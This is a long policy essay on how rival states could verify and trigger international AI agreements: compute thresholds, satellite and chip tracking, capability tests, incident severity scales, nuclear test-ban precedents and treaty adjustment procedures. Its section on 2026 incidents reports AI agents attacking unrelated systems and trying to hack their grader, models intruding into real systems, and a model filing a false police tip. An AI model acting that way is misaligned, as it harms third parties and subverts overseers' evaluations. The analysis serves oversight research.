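Two laws already use training compute as a trigger. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

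California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning as well as initial training. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

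Under both laws, the threshold only determines which developers must test and report, and crossing it doesn't stop a training run. A false alarm is therefore a fairly small burden for a large company, which makes this a sensible use for a signpost that tracks danger imperfectly. Treaty proposals often attach stricter consequences to the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a ceiling between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

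Both laws also rely on developers to count their own compute. A regulator can demand the records and fine a company for false ones, but a foreign government can do neither.

### What an outside state can see

A foreign government can use satellites to find most data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that large need cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of their size. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it uses the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure is based on a single analysis. The software used in that analysis found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included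 only four smaller sites.

How much this matters depends on the compute limit. If a site has *N* chips and each performs *r* useful operations a second, a training run of *C* operations takes

*C* / (*N* × *r*) seconds.

An H100 might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its peak speed, which gives the following times.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
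|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | No |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Yes, and hiding it is difficult |

Satellites are thus fairly well suited to verifying a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, since a site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year to exceed it. The 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty would be much harder to verify, because 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month. A stricter limit is safer only if states can detect violations. The table's figures are also for runs at a single site. A developer that could split a run among many small sites might escape notice even at the higher limit, and a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

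Governments can count chips as well as buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but located the sites of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If states tracked every chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

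What outsiders can't see is how the chips are being used. A data center that is training a dangerous model may draw much the same power as one that is answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, a state needs access to the site or to people who work there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of getting this information, each largely independent of the others:

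| Method | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip did | Suppliers might tamper with them, and some chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared use | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | A check that declared uses add up to the total | Someone must still develop ways to detect faked records |
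| Whistleblowers | Reports of hidden sites or false declarations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Other states may be unable to check it |

With little preparation, states could begin using the methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. They also limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, the scale at which frontier developers now work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think rivals can probably see each other's projects fairly well because the projects are this large, but warn that this could change.

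Training compute therefore scores only "fair" on measurement, although it is a simple quantity. States can observe from outside the capacity for a large training run, but to confirm the run itself they need the developer's records and a way to check them.

### Capability tests and research speed

Test results reflect the danger more directly, but two states may not agree on what a result means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts these results with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, American inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked very similar. They could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because the two carried different numbers of warheads.

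An AI model's score, by contrast, depends on the tasks, the tools it can use and how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. A state could give its own model a low score and its rival's a high one by trying much harder when testing the rival's. AI systems are also changing faster than auditors' ways of evaluating them, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026).

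Tests also expose secrets on both sides. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains knowledge that neither government wants to spread. Whoever runs the test needs extensive access to the model and could record its answers to train another model.

Narrower claims would be easier for rival states to verify together. Two teams can check that a model completed 12 of 50 agreed tasks with a given set of tools, but nobody can check a statement that it is safe. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn general goals into concrete claims of this kind. They also call for research on verification that both countries trust, and caution that some available methods are more mature than others.

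A speed-up in AI research would be a valuable warning because it shortens the time left to prepare for every other danger. It is also the hardest signpost to observe from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, roughly one server. Developers still need larger runs to find out which ideas work at scale. Those runs are easier to detect, but a state that waits for them will learn of the acceleration late.

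A government can ask developers in its own country for information about their AI work. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that American developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, using figures that an auditor can check, and that they report important changes within four business days. Sharing the same reports with a rival government would be much harder, for the same reason that Anthropic redacted METR's evidence.

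States might exchange less revealing information, with each reporting only whether its fastest developer was below 1.5 times its earlier pace, between 1.5 and 2 times, or above 2 times. Scher also suggests testing models for gains that a developer's declared activities can't explain. Such tests could expose a false report, but only after the developer had finished the research.

### What the incidents of 2026 would have triggered

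One advantage of incidents over tests is that they happen in the real world, sometimes with outside witnesses. Three cases from 2026 show how useful incidents might be.

The most serious incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. METR published an investigation on August 26, so other governments could read an outside account.

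Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real but had not tried to hide what they did.

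The last case had almost trivial effects. In July a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

To use such events as triggers, states would need an agreed measure of severity. The nuclear industry has one, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which international agencies introduced in 1990 to explain events to the public. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are level 0. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material within a site, and failures of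 safety measures. An event that involves only failed safety measures can't be rated above level 3, even if it nearly caused a disaster.

A similar scale for AI might have rated the three cases like this:

| Case | Who made it public | Possible level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Outside investigators published an account | 2 or 3 | Little harm, but coordinated attacks and an attempt to corrupt the grading |
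| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | The developer | 2 | Models entered real systems after a basic safeguard failed |
| False police tip | The developer, after about two months | 0 or 1 | No lasting harm, but the developer's monitoring missed it |

On this scale, a level 4 trigger would not have fired for any of these cases. Whether a level 3 trigger fired would have depended entirely on how the raters judged the OpenAI case. Amodei would presumably argue for a high rating, because he thinks a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. A government reluctant to act could reply that a severity scale should rate what happened, not what a future model might have done. Negotiators would have to agree beforehand on whether near misses count. Counting them seems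 better, since a scale that counts only harm gives no early warning.

Even when states agree on a scale, rating an event on it can be slow. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, soon raised the rating to 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the accident began. A treaty obligation triggered by a level 7 rating would have started a month late.

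The false tip also exposes a weakness in reporting deadlines, which often run from the day a developer discovers an incident, as California's does. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report. States could also require developers to search their records at set intervals, which would limit the delay. The Philadelphia police might have been able to report the tip themselves if they had known an AI model sent it.

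Counting incidents is no better than rating them individually. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor collects incidents from news reports, so the total rises with press coverage and the number of people using AI, as well as with danger. It is mildly encouraging that the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, used the OECD's figures.

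A trigger based on reported incidents also penalizes honesty, since the state that investigates most thoroughly will report the most incidents. It would be safer for a moderate incident to trigger a joint investigation and new tests. Any heavier obligations would then depend on the findings. A direct channel between Washington and Beijing, like the one in IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, could carry the first report.

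### How two rivals calibrated one instrument

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar measurement problem with nuclear tests. In early 1963 they were discussing a ban on all tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

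Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on July 3, 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two delegations wrote it in five weeks. The limit was a real constraint, since the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 larger tests between 1972 and 1976 and the United States at least 13.

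At that size, detecting an explosion and recognizing it as nuclear were easy, as *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* explains. The hard part was estimating the yield. Seismologists used a relationship of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude of the seismic waves, *Y* is the yield, and *a* and *b* come from explosions of known size. The value of *a* depends on the rock. American scientists knew it for their own site in Nevada, where the softer rock absorbed more of the blast than the hard rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore produced stronger waves than an American test of the same size.

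Suppose *b* is 0.75 and the Soviet rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. Anyone who uses the Nevada value of *a* will overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful test of 120 kilotons will look like an illegal one of 300. More seismometers won't correct this, because the yield estimates from all of them will be too high.

The negotiators understood the problem, so their treaty required each side to give the other the yields and locations of some past tests, along with details of the rock there. But the exchange would happen only after both had ratified, and ratification stalled, partly because American critics accused the Soviet Union of cheating. Without the data, scientists couldn't refute the accusation. Both countries observed the limit from 1976 anyway, but without the measures everyone agreed were needed to verify it.

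In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting its estimates of Soviet test yields for the difference in geology between the two countries' test sites, which brought many of the tests back under the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* portrayed this as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, and the Reagan administration later declared that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that analysts who neglected the geological difference had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly alleged cheating. British seismologists had corrected for the geology more effectively and obtained lower figures, which American officials eventually accepted.

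Science was only part of the dispute. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties and then called them a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring. When one government makes a correction alone, opponents can easily attack it in this way, even if the correction is right.

The two countries finally calibrated their methods together. Talks on new verification rules opened in November 1987, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, the Soviets in Nevada on August 17 and the Americans in Kazakhstan on September 14. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave the yield without relying on distant seismometers. Both sides were satisfied with the results. They agreed on new protocols in June 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the treaty entered into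 force on December 11.

Joint calibration worked because each side saw the instrument tested against an explosion on its own territory. Each learned how accurate the method was and what else it revealed, so neither had to trust a correction the other had made in private. States could calibrate measurements of training compute in a similar way. Each would carry out a training run of known size in one of its own data centers while the other estimated the size from power meters and network taps. They would then compare the estimates with the developer's records and agree on the margin of error.

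The treaty's negotiators also allowed for errors, agreeing that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would lead to consultations and would not count as violations. An AI treaty could include a similar margin. If the instruments were accurate to within a factor of two and showed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP against a limit of 10²⁶, the parties should consult before alleging a violation, because the true figure could be below the limit.

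Another of their solutions may work for AI. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for mining and excavation, and nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. The two governments therefore classified explosions by location. They counted any explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapons test and covered the rest in a separate treaty. AI negotiators could likewise require all large training runs to take place in declared data centers. Inspectors could then treat a large run anywhere else as a violation without having to establish its purpose.

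The precedent applies better to compute than to capability tests. A training run uses a definite amount of compute that instruments can estimate, just as an explosion has a definite yield, but a capability score has no physical quantity to check it against. Two teams could still run the same tests on a model with public weights and find out why their scores differed. They would have to repeat this as models and testing methods changed, whereas the rock under a test site stays the same.

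Sixteen years passed between signature and entry into force, largely because the calibration data was available only after ratification. States that want to use AI triggers should calibrate their instruments before ratifying an agreement, while the results can still influence the limits they choose.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Someone also has to measure the indicators. Amodei wants every frontier developer to follow Anthropic in embedding outside evaluators, who would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Supervisors sometimes work similarly inside banks, and Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

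Embedded evaluators would be most useful for the signposts that outsiders measure least accurately. They could observe how much research AI systems were doing, repeat a suspicious capability test, or notice an incident that the developer had missed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds that on-site inspectors could question employees about their work and examine the hardware by hand.

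External auditing of AI developers is gaining support in the United States. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that leading developers have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers can work under constraints that others can verify, report on and independently audit. If they are right, a treaty could use the same audit records to measure its indicators.

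Beijing is unlikely to trust an auditor paid by an American company, and Washington is just as unlikely to trust a Chinese one. Wagman observes that evaluators inside a company solve the problem of trust within the laboratory but not between strategic rivals. Exchanging evaluators would address the distrust, but an evaluator with an employee's access would see almost everything a rival would want to steal.

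As a compromise, each state's own evaluators could work inside its laboratories, using tests and instruments that both states had calibrated. They would report only the agreed readings, and the other state could demand a limited number of visits to have measurements repeated with its own experts present. As in 1963, technical experts could estimate how much cheating would go undetected with a given number of visits, but governments would have to decide how much they could tolerate.

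## At what level should a trigger be set?

Rival states that accept the same instrument must still choose the reading at which they will act. The trigger must fire early enough for the response to work, and the states must agree on how much doubt they will tolerate when it fires.

### Counting back from the danger

Flood planners find the trigger by taking the level at which a response must be in place and subtracting the rise expected while they prepare it. This works for an indicator that rises by a steady amount each year. Many AI indicators grow by a steady proportion instead, so negotiators would have to divide that level by the growth factor expected over the preparation period.

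Suppose that an indicator doubles every *d* months on its way to a danger level *D*. One doubling time before it gets there, it stands at *D*/2, and two doubling times before, at *D*/4. If the response takes *L* months, the indicator will double *L*/*d* times in the meantime, so

trigger = *D* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

If a response takes 12 months, the trigger is the danger level divided by the indicator's growth factor over those 12 months. An indicator that doubles every three months grows 16-fold, so its trigger must be one-sixteenth of the danger level. One that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold, so its trigger must be about 40%.

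Both rates match recent measurements. The faster one comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 2.3. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

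This does not measure danger, or even research ability as a whole. The tasks run on a single chip and give quick, clear feedback, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component.

The nine-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate of how long the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter takes to double. It measures how fast new capacity is being added worldwide, but not how much any one developer has or how the chips are used. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for the largest AI data center doubles every seven months, and that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

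| Indicator | Doubling time | Trigger for a 12-month response | Trigger for a 3-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier for choosing experiments | 3 months | 6% of danger level | 50% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 5.5 months | 22% | 68% |
| Largest AI data center | 7 months | 30% | 74% |
| Chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 40% | 79% |
| Final score on the same research tasks | 14.6 months | 57% | 87% |

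The top and bottom rows come from the same experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final results with the experts', ignoring how much computing time each had used, and found no acceleration on that measure. Negotiators could therefore get very different triggers from one set of tests, depending on which score they used to define the danger.

The formula is also sensitive to errors in the doubling time. The 95% confidence interval for the three-month figure runs from 1.7 to 5 months. At 5 months, the trigger for a 12-month response is 19% of the danger level, and at 1.7 months it is less than 1%. A sudden change in the trend is just as much of a problem. If states had set a trigger in November 2025, using the 14-month doubling time that held until then, they would have put it at 55% of the danger level. After the trend changed, they would have had about two and a half months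 to respond instead of 12.

The parties should also add the time between tests to *L*, because an indicator can pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If tests are three months apart and the indicator doubles every three months, this halves the trigger again, to 1/32. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, already bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. An AI inspectorate could likewise test most often where the remaining steps to danger would take the least time.

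### Why a fixed compute limit loosens

Another problem with a limit on training compute is that the amount needed to train a dangerous model falls as developers find better algorithms and data. A fixed limit therefore admits more and more capable models. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that states would have to keep lowering the limit. If progress went on long enough, a single consumer chip might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and compute limits would stop working.

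The speed of this threshold drift is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, and forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200. If states set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP today, they would have to lower it at the same rate to keep out equally capable models later.

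| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent limit after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²² FLOP |

At the middle rate, a limit that starts out verifiable drifts down within two years to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too low for satellites to verify well.

Drift may be slower once a limit is in force. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If developers couldn't train larger models, they would get no further benefit from changes like these. But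 as Epoch AI points out, the finding extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability from the rise in ability at a fixed amount of compute. The second is closer to what would happen under a treaty with a fixed limit. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but did far better on a standard test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates this gain at two- to fivefold a year. A treaty might therefore halve its limit every year unless the parties agreed otherwise, which would roughly cancel a twofold gain and at least slow a faster one.

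Before any limit applies, drift multiplies the effect of growth in training compute. If the largest runs grow fourfold in a year and each operation becomes ten times as productive, the largest run will then be equivalent to one 40 times the size of today's largest, using today's methods. States that need 12 months to respond would therefore have to set the trigger at one-fortieth of the danger level.

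### False alarms and missed alarms

Triggers set this early will cause many false alarms. Suppose that there is a 2% chance each year that a model poses a real danger. An annual test detects 90% of real dangers, but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No danger | 98 | 882 | 980 |

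The test is right about 90% of the time, yet only 18 of its 116 alarms, or 15.5%, are real. There are so many more safe years than dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. The test is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to 15.5% and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%.

Requiring a second test to confirm the first makes an alarm much more likely to be real. If the second test has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, the two tests will both detect about 16 of the 20 real dangers, but both will give a false alarm in only about 10 of the 980 safe years. About 62% of double alarms are then real. However, requiring both tests means missing nearly 4 dangers instead of 2.

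The calculation is quicker with odds. Each alarm is nine times as likely in a dangerous year as in a safe one, so it multiplies the odds of danger by nine. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 9 to 49 after one alarm, and reach 81 to 49 after two.

Most of the benefit of requiring two alarms depends on the tests making independent errors. Suppose that in 5% of safe years something fools both tests, such as practice questions that leaked into a model's training data. Each test still has a false-alarm rate of 10%, but now only about 24% of double alarms are real. The American military tries to avoid shared errors by requiring two different kinds of evidence of a missile attack, mainly from infrared satellites and radar, before it retaliates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. For AI, a capability test and a review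 of how a model behaves in real use would probably share fewer errors than two sets of exam questions.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether a 15.5% chance of danger justifies action depends on what the action costs. Under the cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters use, a party should act when

probability of harm × harm the action would avert > cost of the action.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, for a total of $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

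The parties to a treaty would face different costs from a halt. Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage to each of two states, and a halt would prevent all of it. One state has a large AI industry and would lose $200 billion from the halt, so it should halt only if the probability of danger is above 20%. The other would lose $50 billion and should halt above 5%. After one alarm, with the probability at 15.5%, only the second state will want to halt, although both follow the same rule and accept the same evidence. After two alarms, both will want to halt.

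They may also disagree about the danger before any test. If a government thinks the yearly chance is 0.2% instead of 2%, one alarm will raise its estimate to only about 2%, and two will raise it to 14%. Better tests narrow this disagreement, but they don't narrow a difference in costs. A side payment might narrow that difference if the state that wants an earlier trigger covered part of the other's loss.

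By the same rule, a single test of this quality can change a party's decision only if the party's threshold for action lies between 0.2% and 15.5%. A party with a higher threshold won't act even after an alarm, and one with a lower threshold will want to halt even after a clean result. People who expect superintelligence to kill almost everyone may well have a threshold that low.

Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith modeled this by assuming that fewer users comply when forecasters issue warnings on weaker evidence. In the simplest version of the model, when acting costs little compared with the loss, forecasters do best to wait until the probability reaches about 58%, although under the ordinary rule they would warn at a very low probability. But when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, which may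 be closer to the situation with AI, a higher threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5%.

Raising an AI trigger would also reduce lead time. If the measured quantity doubles every three months, raising the trigger from one-sixteenth to one-eighth of the danger level shortens the lead time by three months. It may be better to keep the trigger low and require a second test before the most expensive measures begin.

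### One trigger or several

The table below compares several ways negotiators can combine tests. It uses the same error rates and the same two states, and assumes that tests err independently. The last two columns give each state's average yearly cost, counting both halts and the disasters they fail to prevent. In the graded version, which uses two tests, one alarm activates security measures that cost $5 billion and avert half the harm, and two alarms activate a halt.

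| Rule | Real dangers that lead to a halt | Halts that are justified | Yearly cost if a halt costs $200 billion | Yearly cost if a halt costs $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0% | – | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| One test | 90% | 15.5% | $25.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Either of two tests | 99% | 10% | $41.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Both of two tests | 81% | 62% | $9.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
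| Two of three tests | 97% | 41% | $9.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Graded, two tests | 81% | 62% | $8.1 billion | $4.2 billion |

For the state with the large AI industry, halting on a single test is worse than never halting. Letting either of two tests trigger a halt is worse still, because the harm from extra false alarms far outweighs the benefit of catching a few more dangers. Letting any one test trigger a halt makes more sense when each test covers a different danger, since a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons won't detect one that can break into power grids. Even then, each new trigger adds false alarms.

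Requiring two of three tests catches more real dangers and gives fewer false alarms than relying on one. It is the cheapest rule for the state that would lose less from a halt. The other state does slightly better by requiring two out of two, but the difference is less than $1 billion a year, so two of three looks like a reasonable compromise if the parties want a single trigger for a halt.

The graded rule saves the first state a little more, but the table understates its main advantage, which is time. Suppose a halt takes 12 months to arrange, and nine of those are preparation, such as installing monitoring equipment. If the indicator doubles every three months, a single trigger for the whole response must fire at one-sixteenth of the danger level, when the evidence is weakest. With graded triggers, only the preparation has to begin then. The halt itself needs three months, so its trigger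 can be set at half the danger level, and testers can run the second test between the two triggers.

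## How can a treaty tighten without new ratification?

If the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling about tenfold a year, a limit set today will be far too loose by the time most legislatures could ratify a new one. Some treaties have procedures that avoid the wait. An adjustment changes a treaty's existing limits by a vote that binds every party. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline.

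### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Its main targets at first were CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The original limits, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 2*, were modest. Developed countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. They had to freeze their use of halons but not cut it.

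Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten these limits. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the proposal. It then binds all of them, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them of the decision.

Parties have used this procedure repeatedly since 1990. The table gives the main changes up to 2007.

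| Meeting | Main adjustments |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs: phase-out by 2000 instead of a 50% cut. Halons: phase-out by 2000 instead of a freeze |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC phase-out moved forward to 1996 and halon phase-out to 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs, which were replacing CFCs; an end date of 2010 for methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out in developed countries moved forward to 2005 |
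| Beijing, 1999 | CFCs that developed countries could still make for developing ones fall to zero by 2010 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out in developing countries moved forward from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing equipment |

Within about five years, governments that had ratified a 50% cut in CFCs were thus bound to stop using them almost entirely. Adjustments can do much more than correct technical details. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* does, however, let the parties permit uses they agree are essential, even after a phase-out.

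Expert panels advise governments on these votes, but the governments decide. Under Article 6, the parties must assess the controls at least every four years, using panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technical experts matter as much as the atmospheric scientists, because governments are more willing to ban a chemical once they have been shown what can replace it.

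The voting rule has changed once. In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a change. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing and developed countries, so either group can block a change but an individual country no longer can.

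The 1987 text also made a 50% cut in CFCs automatic unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted to keep the old limit therefore needed a large majority on its side, whereas under most treaties it would only need enough votes to block the change.

### When an amendment is still necessary

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments were in force for all parties by March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, did not take effect until August 1992.

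The Kigali Amendment took longer. Many firms had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties could not limit HFCs by adjustment because HFCs were not on the lists. They began formal talks on HFCs in 2009 and agreed on the amendment on October 15, 2016. It entered into force on January 1, 2019, according to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). By January 2024, more than seven years after its adoption, 156 parties had ratified it and about 40 had not. Now that HFCs are on the lists, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment.

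Even an adjustment is slow compared with AI development. The parties adopted the Vienna adjustments on December 7, 1995, the UN sent its notice two months later, and most of the changes took effect on August 5, 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took about 14 months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training runs will grow about fivefold in that time. An AI treaty could shorten the notice periods, but governments would then have less time to study a proposal and change their own rules.

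### Silence as consent at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, faced a worse delay in the 1960s. Under its early conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. Governments were slow to accept amendments even when they had no objection. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) received enough acceptances. Governments eventually wrote a new convention in 1974 to incorporate them.

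The 1974 version of SOLAS treats silence as consent for most technical rules. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the procedure:

1. Two-thirds of the governments present and voting adopt the amendment.
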